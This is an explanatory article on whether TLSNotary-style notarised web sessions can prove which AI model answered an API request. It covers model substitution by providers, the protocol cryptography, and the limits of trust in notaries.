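# Can a notarised TLS session prove which AI model answered an API request?

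## What would someone have to prove about an answer from a hosted model?

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and customers reach it over the internet. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which together with the software that runs them determine the text it produces. Programs usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a web address that accepts requests in a fixed format. The customer can see the request and the response, but not how the servers produced the response.

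A provider is the company that answers requests at a model API. First-party providers serve models they made themselves, while hosts serve models that somebody else made. There may also be a reseller between the customer and the provider. A reseller is a router or an unofficial gateway that passes requests on to a provider, or claims to.

Many customers trust the provider, and that may be enough for their own purposes, but convincing somebody else takes evidence. For example, a researcher may publish a dangerous answer from a model, and the provider may deny that its model gave it. The researcher's log file can't settle the dispute, because the researcher could have typed it. TLSNotary and similar protocols, known as zkTLS, provide stronger evidence. They produce a notarised transcript, which is a record of a web session backed by the signed statement of a witness who took part in it. (TLS,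 or Transport Layer Security, is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic.) How much such a transcript can show about a model depends on what the customer is trying to prove.

### One request and one response

Here is an invented call to an invented provider, cut down to the parts that matter. The customer's program sends a request, written in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields:

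```
POST /v1/responses
Host: api.provider.example
Authorization: Bearer [the customer's secret API key]

{
  "model": "heron-large",
  "input": "In which year did the Tay Bridge collapse?"
}
```

The server answers:

```
{
  "id": "resp-7f3a",
  "created": 1796117400,
  "model": "heron-large-2026-08-14",
  "output": "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879.",
  "usage": {
    "input_tokens": 12,
    "output_tokens": 11,
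    "total_tokens": 23
  }
}
```

Real responses are longer but have much the same structure. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists an identifier for the response, its creation time in seconds since 1970, the text, the model, and usage statistics. The usage statistics count tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models read and write. They matter because providers charge by the token.

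The key field is `model`, which appears in both the request and the response. In the request, the customer names the model they want. In the response, the server's software fills in the text, which OpenAI documents as the model used for the completion. Both strings are model identifiers, or labels that name a model.

The two strings in the sample differ for an innocent reason. The customer asked for an alias, a short name that the provider can point to a newer version of a model. The server replied with the identifier of a dated snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, for example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. But a name without a date isn't always an alias. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6`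 is itself a snapshot, and Anthropic says the weights under that name will never change.

### Three claims about the answer

Someone who holds up the sample response and says "heron-large wrote this" is making three claims at once:

1. These bytes came from this server. The JSON object above left `api.provider.example` in reply to the request above.
2. The provider says that model X wrote them. Its own response attributes the sentence about the Tay Bridge to `heron-large-2026-08-14`.
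3. The weights of model X did write them.

We can call these the origin claim, the label claim and the weights claim. The label claim follows easily from the origin claim. If the bytes came from the provider's server and include a `model` field, then the provider has named a model in a form anyone can read. A verifier only has to check whose server it was, because a transcript of a session with a reseller contains the reseller's statement, and the reseller may have written the field itself.

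The step from label to weights is different because it requires proof that the label is true. The text of the answer is little help, since many models can give the date the Tay Bridge fell, and a weaker model in the heron family could well have produced the same sentence word for word. The question is therefore how much of this chain, from origin to label to weights, a notarised session can prove to a third party, and what other evidence that person would need for the rest.

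### Model substitution

A mismatch between a model's label and the weights that produced the answer is a practical concern because providers have an incentive to create one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The definition includes altered versions of the advertised model as well as other models.

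The crudest substitution uses a model from another family, such as a Mistral model in place of a Llama. A smaller model from the same family is harder to notice. Developers commonly sell models in several sizes. OpenAI's *Models*, for example, recommends GPT-5.6 Sol for complex work, Terra for a balance of intelligence and cost, and Luna for cheap, high-volume work. A provider could also serve an older release under its successor's name, or a fine-tuned variant, which is a copy with some further training. The subtlest substitute is a quantised copy, which stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits and keeps much of the original's ability.

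The motive is mostly money, because a provider that charges the large model's price and runs a smaller one keeps the savings. Cai and colleagues give the example of a host that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, and serves the 70-billion version or an 8-bit copy. At two bytes per weight, the full model needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, before any working space. An 8-bit copy needs half of that, and the 70-billion version needs about 140 gigabytes. The customer's bill depends on the model's name, whatever hardware is used. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the sample call would cost about seven hundredths of a cent, and a million calls like it would cost $670.

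A provider may substitute models for reasons other than greed, such as sending requests to whichever variant has spare capacity when load is heavy. Cai and colleagues allow that this can be benign in intent, but they object when the provider doesn't disclose it. A scientist who studies one model and unknowingly receives another may publish findings about the wrong model, and a developer who tested one version for safety may be running another that nobody tested. By the same reasoning, moving an alias to a newer snapshot isn't substitution as long as the provider has said that aliases move and reports the snapshot correctly.

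To make the problem testable, Cai and colleagues state it in terms of probabilities. A language model doesn't have one answer to a prompt $x$. It has a distribution over possible outputs $y$, and each response is a draw from it. Write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the distribution of the model that the provider specifies, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for that of whatever the provider really runs. The provider is honest if

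$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

for all the prompts $x$ that the user might send, and a substitution has occurred if the two differ for some of them. An auditor collects responses from the API, compares them with responses from a trusted copy of the specified model, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

This is close to the weights claim but not identical to it. The equation describes a provider's behaviour over many prompts, whereas the weights claim is about one particular answer. If a provider sent 80 per cent of requests to the right model and the rest to a cheap one, the equation would fail, but the weights claim would still be true of 80 per cent of the answers. Identical weights can also behave differently. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier but says that the machinery around them, such as the request router, the safety classifiers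 and the sampling logic that picks each token, can change and occasionally shifts the model's visible behaviour a little. An auditor could therefore detect a real difference in output even though the weights were the same.

In every form of substitution, the bytes come from the provider's server and the `model` field contains the name the customer paid for, so the origin and label claims are true and only the weights claim is false. Even a strong proof of the first two claims therefore does not rule out substitution, the fraud that customers have most reason to fear. Such a proof may still be worth having, because it would stop a provider from denying what it said, but even the origin claim is hard to prove.

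### What TLS vouches for

TLS protects the sample call and gives the customer good grounds to believe the origin claim. A saved copy of the session doesn't give other people the same grounds, because of how the two computers establish trust and how they use it afterwards.

Before the customer's program (the client) and the server exchange any JSON, they run a handshake. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, sets out the steps. The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, and the server sends back its own half. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the client picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, while the server picks $b$ and sends $g^b$. They do the arithmetic in a group where nobody knows a practical way to recover $a$ or $b$ from what was sent. Both sides can now compute $g^{ab}$, but an eavesdropper who saw both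 messages cannot. The client and server derive the same set of keys from this shared secret and use them for this session only.

At this point the client shares keys with another party but doesn't know who it is. The server therefore sends a certificate, which ties a public key to a domain name and is issued by a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust for this purpose). It also sends a digital signature over the handshake so far. Only the holder of the matching private key could have produced that signature, so the client knows that the other party controls the key for `api.provider.example`. The two sides then confirm that they hold the same secrets, which completes the handshake.

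To get the most basic type of TLS certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the domain, for instance by answering an email sent to its administrator or publishing a value in its DNS records. Nobody checks which company is applying. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules for publicly trusted server certificates, define a separate class for certificates that also validate an organisation. A customer who connects to `api.provider.example` has evidence about whoever controls that name. The customer knows only from elsewhere, usually the provider's own documentation, that the provider controls the name and uses it for its model API. Neither class of certificate contains anything about the software behind the domain or the model's weights.

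### Why a saved session proves nothing to an outsider

The server's signature covers the TLS handshake but not the JSON in the response. TLS splits the traffic into records and protects each one with symmetric cryptography, in which both sides use the same key.

Part of that protection is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on both the message and the key. If $m$ is the response and $k$ the key, the server computes $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ and sends the tag with the encrypted message. The client recomputes the tag from what it received. If a single character has changed on the way, the tags will not match. TLS 1.3 combines encryption and tagging into one operation, called authenticated encryption, but the principle is the same. TLS uses separate keys for the two directions of traffic, but this does not solve the problem, because the client still needs the key for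 the server's messages to read and check the response.

Suppose the customer wants to embarrass the provider. She makes the sample call and saves everything, including the keys. She then decrypts the response, changes "1879" to "1897", encrypts the altered text $m'$ under the server's key, and computes a new tag $t' = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m')$. The result will pass every check an outsider could run. The certificate and the server's signature are authentic, since she did complete a handshake with that server, and the tag matches the text. She could just as easily have rewritten the `model` field or invented the whole response.

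An outsider needs $k$ to check the tag, and even then learns only that someone who knew $k$ computed it, which could be the customer or the server. The customer knows that she forged nothing, so she can conclude that the tag came from the server. TLS is designed only to provide a secure channel between two endpoints, so its failure to convince outsiders isn't a defect. As Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) put it in *DECO*, "TLS alone does not prove data provenance". TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* rates a session that someone ran alone as exactly as convincing as a screenshot.

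One remedy is for the server to sign its responses. The customer never holds the private key needed to sign, so she could not have forged a signed response and could show it to anyone as proof that it came from the server. Zhang and colleagues considered this for websites in general and saw two drawbacks. Every site would have to change its software, and each site would decide which data its users could take elsewhere with proof of its origin. The second drawback is more serious for a model API, because the provider would choose which of its answers could be used as evidence against it.

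The other remedy needs nothing from the server. The customer can forge a transcript because she has the server's key with nobody watching. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the protocol prevents this by making another party a participant in the connection. That party has to be there while the session runs, because after it ends no cryptography can distinguish the customer's honest copy from an altered one.

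## How does TLSNotary make a web session into evidence?

TLSNotary began as a way to settle disputes over bitcoin trades. In April 2013 Dan Smidt proposed on the Bitcoin Talk forum that somebody who had paid by bank transfer could prove it with a cryptographic record of the bank's web page, and a first version followed in June 2014. According to the project's history, TLSNotary stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2. A team with funding from the Ethereum Foundation began to rebuild it in 2022.

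The default mode of the rebuilt protocol, MPC-TLS, is named after secure multi-party computation (MPC), a set of techniques that let people compute a result from their combined inputs without showing each other those inputs. The prover, here the customer who queries the model API, and the verifier, an extra participant in the connection, together do the work that a single client does in ordinary TLS. Neither holds the full keys while the session is running. The prover therefore cannot forge a response when the real one arrives, and she has to commit to her copy before she gains the means to forge one.

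### Sharing the key exchange

In an ordinary handshake the client picks one secret number. In MPC-TLS the prover and the verifier pick one each, and the server unknowingly deals with the sum of the two. Modern TLS usually runs the Diffie–Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve, where a secret number $d$ multiplies a public starting point $G$ instead of serving as an exponent. TLSNotary's *Key Exchange* sets out the steps, given here with the subscripts S, P and V for server, prover and verifier:

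1. The server sends its public key $Q_S = d_S G$ to the prover, who forwards it to the verifier.
2. The prover picks a secret $d_P$ and computes $Q_P = d_P G$. The verifier picks a secret $d_V$ and sends the prover $Q_V = d_V G$.
3. The prover sends the server the sum, $Q_P + Q_V$, as if it were one client's public key.
4. The prover computes the point $d_P Q_S$, and the verifier computes $d_V Q_S$.

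The server multiplies the key it received by its own secret, as it would for any client, and gets

$$d_S(Q_P + Q_V) = d_P Q_S + d_V Q_S$$

The secret the server now holds is the sum of two points. The prover has one and the verifier has the other. They can't add the points directly, because whoever saw both would know the whole secret.

TLS uses only the $x$ coordinate of the sum, which it calls the pre-master secret. If the prover's point is $(x_P, y_P)$ and the verifier's is $(x_V, y_V)$, the rule for adding points on the curve gives

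$$x = \left(\frac{y_V - y_P}{x_V - x_P}\right)^2 - x_P - x_V$$

The prover and verifier each want to end up with an additive share of $x$, which is a number that adds to the other party's share to give $x$. The addition is modulo a large prime, so a single share looks random. If the prime were 97, for example, a prover with the share 79 and a verifier with the share 60 would jointly hold the secret 42, because 79 + 60 = 139, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. The prover could not work out the secret from 79 alone, because any secret is possible given that share.

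The last two terms of the formula are already in the right form, with one belonging to each party. The squared fraction is harder because it mixes their numbers. The parties first convert its top and bottom into multiplicative shares, which are pairs of numbers whose product is the value in question. The top becomes $A_V A_P$ and the bottom $B_V B_P$. Each party can now divide and square its own numbers in private, which gives $C_V = (A_V/B_V)^2$ and $C_P = (A_P/B_P)^2$. A second conversion turns the product $C_V C_P$ back into a sum $D_V + D_P$, and so

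$$x = (D_V - x_V) + (D_P - x_P)$$

The verifier can compute the first bracket and the prover the second.

The conversions can be built from oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of them, without the sender learning which. TLSNotary's *Computing MAC in 2PC* shows how this works for a similar conversion later in the session. Suppose the prover holds $u$, the verifier holds $v$, and they want two numbers whose product is $u + v$. The prover picks a random number $R$. They run one oblivious transfer for each bit of $v$, and the prover builds the messages so that the ones the verifier receives add up to $R(u + v)$. The prover keeps $R^{-1}$, so the two parties' numbers multiply to $u + v$, and neither party has learned the other's input.

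A cheating party could feed false values into these conversions. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) describes a version in which the parties guard against this by running the calculation twice with their roles swapped and checking that the results agree.

TLS next derives the session keys from the pre-master secret by repeated hashing, which doesn't reduce to a few sums and products. The parties can do this calculation with a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate so that the other can run the circuit without seeing the values inside. Each party enters its share of the pre-master secret and gets back a share of each session key. The full key would be $k = k_P \oplus k_V$, where $\oplus$ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. TLSNotary's *Handshake* explains that the parties then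 complete the handshake with these shares, and that the connection looks like regular TLS to an outside observer.

### Encrypting the request

The customer's request about the Tay Bridge contains her secret API key, so the verifier has to help encrypt it without reading it. A common cipher suite in TLS is AES-GCM, which encrypts a running counter with the session key and XORs the result with the text, 16 bytes at a time. For a block of text $m$ the calculation is

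$$c = \mathrm{AES}_{k_P \oplus k_V}(\mathrm{counter}) \oplus m$$

The prover supplies $k_P$ and $m$, the verifier supplies $k_V$, and both of them see the ciphertext $c$.

The request also needs an authentication tag. Because the keys are shared, the customer can no longer compute a tag for altered text by herself, as she did when she changed 1879 to 1897. In AES-GCM the tag depends on a secret $H$, which is what AES produces when it encrypts a block of zeros with the session key. If the ciphertext has blocks $X_1$ to $X_n$, the tag is

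$$t = X_1 H^n \oplus X_2 H^{n-1} \oplus \cdots \oplus X_n H \oplus E$$

where $E$ is one more encrypted counter value. (The full standard adds blocks for the record's header and length.) The multiplication is a special kind, in a number system with $2^{128}$ elements where XOR plays the part of addition.

The prover and verifier hold shares of both secrets, with $H = H_P \oplus H_V$ and $E = E_P \oplus E_V$. For a ciphertext of one block, the tag splits neatly:

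$$t = (X_1 H_P \oplus E_P) \oplus (X_1 H_V \oplus E_V)$$

Each party computes one bracket. The verifier sends its result to the prover, who combines the two results into the tag and attaches it to the request. She still can't compute a valid tag for any other ciphertext.

Longer messages take more work because they need higher powers of $H$, and the cube of a sum isn't the sum of the cubes. The parties therefore convert their additive shares of $H$ into multiplicative ones. $H^3$ is then the product of the cubes of the two shares, so each party can raise its own share to the power it needs. They then convert the results back to additive shares. Even powers take almost no work, because in this number system $(a \oplus b)^2 = a^2 \oplus b^2$. The two middle terms of the expansion are identical, and XORing a value with itself gives zero. For a one-kilobyte request, which has 64 blocks, this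 avoids about half of the conversions.

### Receiving the response

The server encrypts its response and attaches an authentication tag, as in any TLS session. The prover receives both, but she can't check the tag or read the response alone. TLSNotary's *Encryption, Decryption, and MAC Computation* describes how the two parties first compute the correct tag together and compare it with the one received. If the tags match, the parties decrypt the response together, and only the prover sees the text.

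Kalka and Kirejczyk show how the prover can keep the text to herself even though the verifier helps to decrypt it. She picks a random mask $z$, and the joint calculation outputs

$$\mathrm{AES}_{k_P \oplus k_V}(\mathrm{counter}) \oplus z$$

She removes the mask and XORs the result with the ciphertext to recover the text. The verifier doesn't know $z$, so it learns nothing from the masked value.

At this stage the prover knows that the answer was "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879", but the verifier knows only that a genuine response arrived. The prover might later misreport the answer, so she has to make a commitment to it now. A commitment is a value that fixes a piece of text without revealing it, such as a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text together with a random number. She can later open the commitment by revealing the text and the number, but she can't open it to different text.

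The prover has to make the commitment before the verifier reveals anything that would make forgery possible. An earlier design, still documented on TLSNotary's old website, shows this order most clearly. The notary handed over its shares of the session keys only after the prover had sent it a hash of the response. With the complete keys, the prover could encrypt and tag any text she liked, but a forgery wouldn't match the hash the notary already had.

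The 2024 design in Kalka and Kirejczyk's review takes the commitment from the garbled circuit itself. The verifier's circuit represents each bit of the text with one of two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. The prover receives only the strings for the text's actual bits, and she commits to them before the verifier reveals how the strings in each pair are related. The characters 7 and 9 differ in three bits in ASCII, so to change 1879 to 1897 she would need six strings she never received.

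Since its alpha.8 release, TLSNotary has used a system called QuickSilver for proofs instead of garbled circuits (TLSNotary, 2025). QuickSilver produces zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The prover can use one to show that a hash she has committed to matches the text in the session. These proofs are interactive, so the verifier must be online to exchange messages with her, but TLSNotary notes that this adds little burden because the protocol already needs both parties online.

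In an earlier version of the protocol, the timing also mattered for the prover's protection. She had to reveal her share of $H$ after the session so that the verifier could check that she had computed the tags honestly. A verifier who could intercept her traffic might trick her into thinking that the session was over, collect her share early and send the server a forged request. The protocol therefore required the server to have closed the connection before she revealed her share. TLSNotary's alpha.6 release removed this disclosure.

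### What the notary signs

The prover doesn't need a notary if the person she wants to convince can join the session as the verifier and check what she reveals directly. But a researcher who wants to publish a dangerous answer from a model has to convince readers who were not there. For them, a notary can take the verifier's place and sign what it observed.

According to TLSNotary's *Notarization*, the notary signs a short document containing one commitment to the text of the session and another to data that identifies the server. The notary sees neither the text nor the server's name, but it can see when the session took place, the lengths of the requests and responses, the number of round trips and the cipher suite.

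The notary learns a hash of all the handshake messages, including the server's certificate. TLSNotary's *Server Identity Privacy* argues that the notary still can't identify the server by trying every public certificate until one produces the right hash, because the handshake also contains a fresh signature from the server, which the notary doesn't see and can't guess.

The notary's attestation on its own therefore does not identify the provider or the model. The prover supplies the rest when she shows the transcript to someone. That person checks the notary's signature and then that the revealed text and server data match the signed commitments. They also check that the certificate is valid for the domain and leads back to a certificate authority they trust. In TLS 1.2 the server signs its half of the key exchange along with random numbers from both sides, which ties the certificate to this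 session. The earlier design also required comparing the `Host` line of the request with the name in the certificate, because one machine can answer for several domains.

All of this assumes the notary didn't help the prover cheat. A cautious reader can ask for attestations from several notaries, as TLSNotary (2023) suggests. The project used to run a public notary server, but it removed the server software in its alpha.13 release and shut down the hosted service, according to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*. Anyone who wants a notarised transcript now has to find another notary or persuade somebody independent to run one.

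### Revealing part of the transcript

The customer can't publish her whole session, because the request contains her API key and anyone who saw the key could run up charges on her account. Selective disclosure lets her reveal some parts of the transcript and hide the rest.

Her commitments determine what she can reveal later. TLSNotary's *Commit Strategy* describes three options. She can commit only to the ranges she already knows she will want to show, which takes the least storage. She can commit to every byte separately, which lets her reveal any stretch of text. Or she can commit to each header and each JSON key and value separately, which is the default in the project's example code. With the sample response, this default would let her show `model` and `output` while hiding the token counts. But she couldn't reveal only half the answer, because she would have committed to the `output`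 value as one piece.

Each extra commitment adds about 250 bytes to a file that the prover keeps. The sample response has roughly 220 characters, so committing to each byte separately would take about 55 kilobytes. The notary's attestation stays the same size however many commitments the prover makes, because it contains only a Merkle root, a single hash computed from all the commitments.

The prover can also prove facts about text that she keeps hidden. TLSNotary's documentation suggests passing the committed hash to a general-purpose zero-knowledge system, such as Noir. A customer might use this to show, without revealing the exact number, that the provider billed her for more than a thousand tokens. Readers of a partly blank transcript can see where text is hidden, but the prover can still mislead them by choosing carefully what to hide.

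### Proxy mode

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* announced a second mode in April 2026 that removes most of the joint computation. In this mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the prover and the server and records all of it. The prover performs a normal TLS handshake through the verifier, so she has the full session keys and the verifier has none of them. She could easily forge a response with those keys, but the verifier already has the encrypted records that the server sent.

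The verifier still doesn't know what the records contain, and it can't simply take the prover's word for the key. With this type of encryption any key will turn any ciphertext into some string of bytes, so a different key would give a different "response". The prover therefore has to show that her keys are the ones from the session that the verifier relayed. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the two parties set up the zero-knowledge calculations before the session and run the proof after it ends, in three steps:

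1. The prover shows that she knows a master secret (the value from which TLS 1.2 derives its session keys) and that it leads to a certain set of keys. The same calculation gives the values that should appear in the two Finished messages, which close the handshake and depend on everything exchanged in it. The master secret itself stays hidden.
2. The parties check these values against the encrypted Finished messages that the verifier relayed. A match means that the prover's master secret belongs to this handshake, since only somebody who took part in the key exchange could know it.
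3. The prover proves what the server's secret $H$ was. The verifier uses it to recompute the tag on every record of application data that the server sent, and compares the results with the tags it recorded. This ties the response to the same handshake.

The prover can then reveal or hide parts of the transcript exactly as in MPC-TLS.

The weak point is the network between the verifier and the server. The prover has the session keys, so she could give them to an accomplice on that part of the route. The accomplice would let the real handshake through, then replace the server's answer with a forgery that has a valid tag. The verifier would record the forgery as the server's answer. TLSNotary's announcement warns that attackers could redirect the verifier to a fake server by hijacking DNS, which looks up internet addresses, or BGP, which routes traffic. In MPC-TLS the prover has no complete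 key to hand over, so controlling the network doesn't help her.

| | MPC-TLS | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the server | The prover | The verifier |
| Who has the full session keys during the session | Only the server | The server and the prover |
| Does the verifier learn which server it is? | Not by default | Yes |
| What the verifier learns of the text | What the prover reveals | What the prover reveals |
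| What must be true of the network | Nothing in particular | Nobody can tamper with traffic between the verifier and the server |

TLSNotary recommends MPC-TLS when the stakes are high and proxy mode when speed matters more. TLSNotary (2026) reports that proxy mode is about ten times as fast on real connections. A customer who suspects her provider of fraud has another reason to choose MPC-TLS. In proxy mode the provider sees the verifier's internet address, and if it recognised that address, it could handle those requests more carefully than everyone else's. In MPC-TLS the request comes from the customer's own address. The timing of the messages may still be slightly unusual, and TLSNotary accepts that statistical analysis might detect this.

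### DECO and other approaches

The academic protocol closest to MPC-TLS is DECO, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019. It appeared while work on TLSNotary was paused and helped prompt the rebuild three years later. TLSNotary also replaced its original terms "auditee" and "auditor" with "prover" and "verifier" after DECO used them.

DECO also begins with a handshake in which the prover and the verifier split the client's secret between them. What they split afterwards depends on the cipher. Some older TLS cipher suites use separate keys for encryption and authentication tags. With these, DECO gives the prover the whole encryption key and splits only the tag key, so she can encrypt and decrypt alone and needs the verifier's help only with the tags. AES-GCM uses one key for both, so the parties have to split that key and do more of the computation together.

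In DECO, once the response has arrived, the prover commits to the encrypted session and her share of the key. The verifier then reveals its share, which lets her check the full response. She can then use zero-knowledge proofs to reveal parts of the response or prove statements about it, such as that a bank balance is above some threshold. As in TLSNotary, the evidence depends on the prover making her commitment before she receives the missing key share. DECO was designed mainly for a verifier that takes part in the session and passes facts on to a blockchain, whereas TLSNotary's notary signs a portable record that the prover can show to anyone willing to trust the notary.

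Other systems use a different kind of witness. Kalka and Kirejczyk list Reclaim and Janus, which both predate TLSNotary's own proxy mode, as proxy designs. Others run the TLS client inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can report which software it has loaded. In June 2026 TLSNotary wrote that Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, had moved its payment checks into a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Anyone relying on the record must then trust the chip and the company that vouches for it.

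### Supported versions of TLS

Both modes work only with servers that accept TLS 1.2, the version before the current standard. TLSNotary's *Introduction* lists support for TLS 1.3 as on the roadmap. Kalka and Kirejczyk expected it to arrive in 2024. In May 2026, PSE's *TLSNotary*, the roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops the protocol, listed it as paused and a 1.0 release as planned for the second half of the year. The project announced its Beta 1 release on TLSNotary's blog on 14 November 2026, and its documentation still lists only TLS 1.2.

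Supporting TLS 1.3 would take substantial work because it derives its keys differently, so TLSNotary would need a new joint calculation. It is possible in principle, since DECO's design covers both TLS 1.2 and 1.3. TLSNotary describes TLS 1.2 as almost universally deployed, so this is a small limitation for now. But if a provider stopped accepting TLS 1.2, customers couldn't use TLSNotary in any mode to notarise sessions with its API.

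## What does a valid proof establish, and whom must one trust?

Suppose the customer notarises the sample call about the Tay Bridge in MPC-TLS and publishes everything except her API key. A reader checks the notary's signature, the commitments and the certificate, and finds them in order. The reader then knows the following about each part of the call:

| Part of the call | What the transcript proves | What the reader depends on |
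|---|---|---|
| Domain | The other end of the connection held a private key certified for `api.provider.example` | The certificate authority |
| Time | The session ran at about 09:30 UTC on 1 December 2026 | The notary's clock |
| Request | The customer sent the bytes she reveals | The notary's honesty |
| Response | The server sent the bytes she reveals | The notary's honesty |
| Model identifier | The response contains the field `"model": "heron-large-2026-08-14"` | The notary's honesty, and a view of the surrounding JSON |

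The `created` value in the response, 1796117400, also converts to 09:30 on 1 December, but the provider supplied that value. The notary was present during the session and recorded the time from its own clock. That record also matters for checking the certificate, because certificates expire within months and a reader who opens the transcript a year later has to check whether the certificate was valid during the session.

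Proving the request matters more for a model than for most websites. Zhang and colleagues note that a protocol can skip this proof when the response repeats the query, as a stock quote does when it includes the company's ticker symbol. The sample response doesn't repeat the question. "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879" could just as well be the reply to "Repeat this sentence after me", and only the request shows whether the model was answering a question or repeating a sentence. The request also contains a `model` string, but the customer wrote it, so it isn't evidence of what the provider said.

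DECO comes with a formal definition of what a dishonest prover must be unable to fake. The two sides agree on a request template, $\mathrm{Query}$, with a gap for a secret $\theta$ such as an API key, and on a statement, $\mathrm{Stmt}$, to test against the response. If the verifier accepts the result $b$ as coming from server $S$, the prover must have sent $Q$ to $S$ and received $R$, where

$$Q = \mathrm{Query}(\theta), \qquad R = S(Q), \qquad b = \mathrm{Stmt}(R)$$

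Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server, so they treat $R$ as the truth. That is reasonable for a bank reporting a balance. When the customer suspects the provider itself, $R$ is only what the server sent. The most that a notarised transcript of the sample call can support is therefore this:

A valid proof establishes that, at about the stated time, a server with a key certified for `api.provider.example` received the revealed request and sent the revealed response, including a `model` field with the value `heron-large-2026-08-14`. This assumes that the cryptography and the software are sound, that the certificate authority certified the right party, and that the notary did not collude with the prover.

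A transcript made in proxy mode is also reliable only if nobody tampered with the traffic between the verifier and the server. Neither mode proves which weights the server used, because the server could send the same identifier whichever model it ran.

The condition about software matters in practice. TLSNotary archived its older versions, including a tool called PageSigner, because of a security vulnerability. In September 2023 it warned that the rebuilt protocol had neither a security proof nor an audit. DECO has a security proof based on standard assumptions about elliptic curves and hash functions, but a protocol proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the code.

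### Which server answered

The machine that holds the certified key may not be the one that ran the model. Many companies put a content delivery network in front of their servers. This is a set of machines around the world, run by another company, that answер requests on their behalf. *A Formal Treatment of Accountable Proxying over TLS* lists these networks among the "middleboxes" that need to read or alter the traffic passing through them. To do that, a delivery network usually holds a key certified for the provider's domain. It ends the customer's TLS connection itself and opens another one to the provider. A gateway inside the provider's own network may do the same.

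A notarised session covers only the connection between the customer and the gateway, the first machine to receive the request. The gateway might pass the request to a data centre next door or to a different company, and the transcript would look the same.

This makes little difference to someone who wants to hold the provider accountable for a response, because the provider chose the delivery network and let it answer under the provider's name. The provider could still blame the network for altering the response, but it couldn't accuse the customer of making it up.

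A lookalike domain is dangerous because a notarised session with it would pass every cryptographic check. Anyone can register `api-provider.example`, get a certificate for it in minutes, and run a server that returns whatever JSON they like. The reader therefore has to compare the domain in the proof with the one in the provider's own documentation.

In MPC-TLS, the complete proof establishes which server took part in the exchange, but the notary's signature alone does not. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a proposal for making the actions of AI agents checkable, nevertheless describes the notary's signed commitment as proof that the exchange took place with a specified server. One of TLSNotary's own blog posts paraphrases the notary's attestation in much the same way.

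The notary receives the server's temporary public key, $Q_S$ in the key exchange. According to TLSNotary's code documentation, this key fixes the server's identity without revealing it, because the server signed the temporary key with its certified key. The prover can't produce another domain's signature on the temporary key.

Until the prover shows that signature and the certificate, a reader knows only that somebody had a TLS session with some server, possibly one the customer ran herself. This gap exists only in MPC-TLS, because a proxy verifier knows the domain.

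### Why an outsider has to trust the notary

Cryptographers call TLSNotary a designated-verifier protocol because its proof convinces only the party that acted as verifier. The TLSNotary project says this is true of every zkTLS protocol today.

Because the key is split, neither the customer nor the notary can forge a response alone, but together they hold everything that an ordinary TLS client holds. If the notary gave the customer its share of the keys during the session, she could again change 1879 to 1897 and compute a valid tag. They would still need one real handshake with the provider, because readers will check for the server's signature on the temporary key, but anyone can get that signature by connecting to the server. After the handshake, they could make up the rest of the transcript, and nothing in it would distinguish it from an honest one.

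Nobody else can tell from the transcript whether the notary cheated, so anyone who relies on a notary must trust its neutrality. TLSNotary's FAQ says this, but it also says that the protocol has no trust assumptions. The latter statement applies to people who verify the session themselves.

*VET Your Agent* calls its notary "semi-trusted" and "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can. Cryptography prevents the notary from reading the customer's secrets, but the protocol cannot stop it from helping her lie.

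In a dispute about a model, a proof from a notary with ties to either side is weak evidence. If a rival provider or the researcher's own employer ran the notary, readers would have good reason to doubt an embarrassing transcript even if it passed every check.

### How to depend less on one notary

A sceptic who can be online during the session can act as the verifier without trusting anyone else. For example, a journalist who doubts a researcher's transcript could ask her to send the request again while the journalist's own computer takes the notary's place. But the journalist would be witnessing a new session, and because a model draws a new response each time, the dangerous answer in the transcript may not appear again. The newspaper's readers, who weren't in the new session, would have to trust the journalist.

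A reader can also ask several independent notaries for separate attestations and accept the claim only if enough of them agree. If each of three notaries had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, and these chances were independent, all three would be corrupt in about one case in 8,000. If the reader accepted agreement between any two, the relevant risk would be that at least two were corrupt, which is about one in 140. Independence is doubtful in practice, since notaries might share an owner, a cloud company or a bug. Requiring all three also lets any one of them block the proof by refusing to take part.

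Using several notaries works less well for a model's answer than for a bank balance. An MPC-TLS session has one verifier, so three notaries require three sessions. The bank will report the same balance each time, but the model may word its answer differently. The three attestations would strengthen the claim that the provider labels its responses `heron-large-2026-08-14`, but the proof of each exact wording would still depend on one notary. If the provider lets customers fetch a stored response by its `id`, the customer could avoid this problem by fetching the same answer once with each notary.

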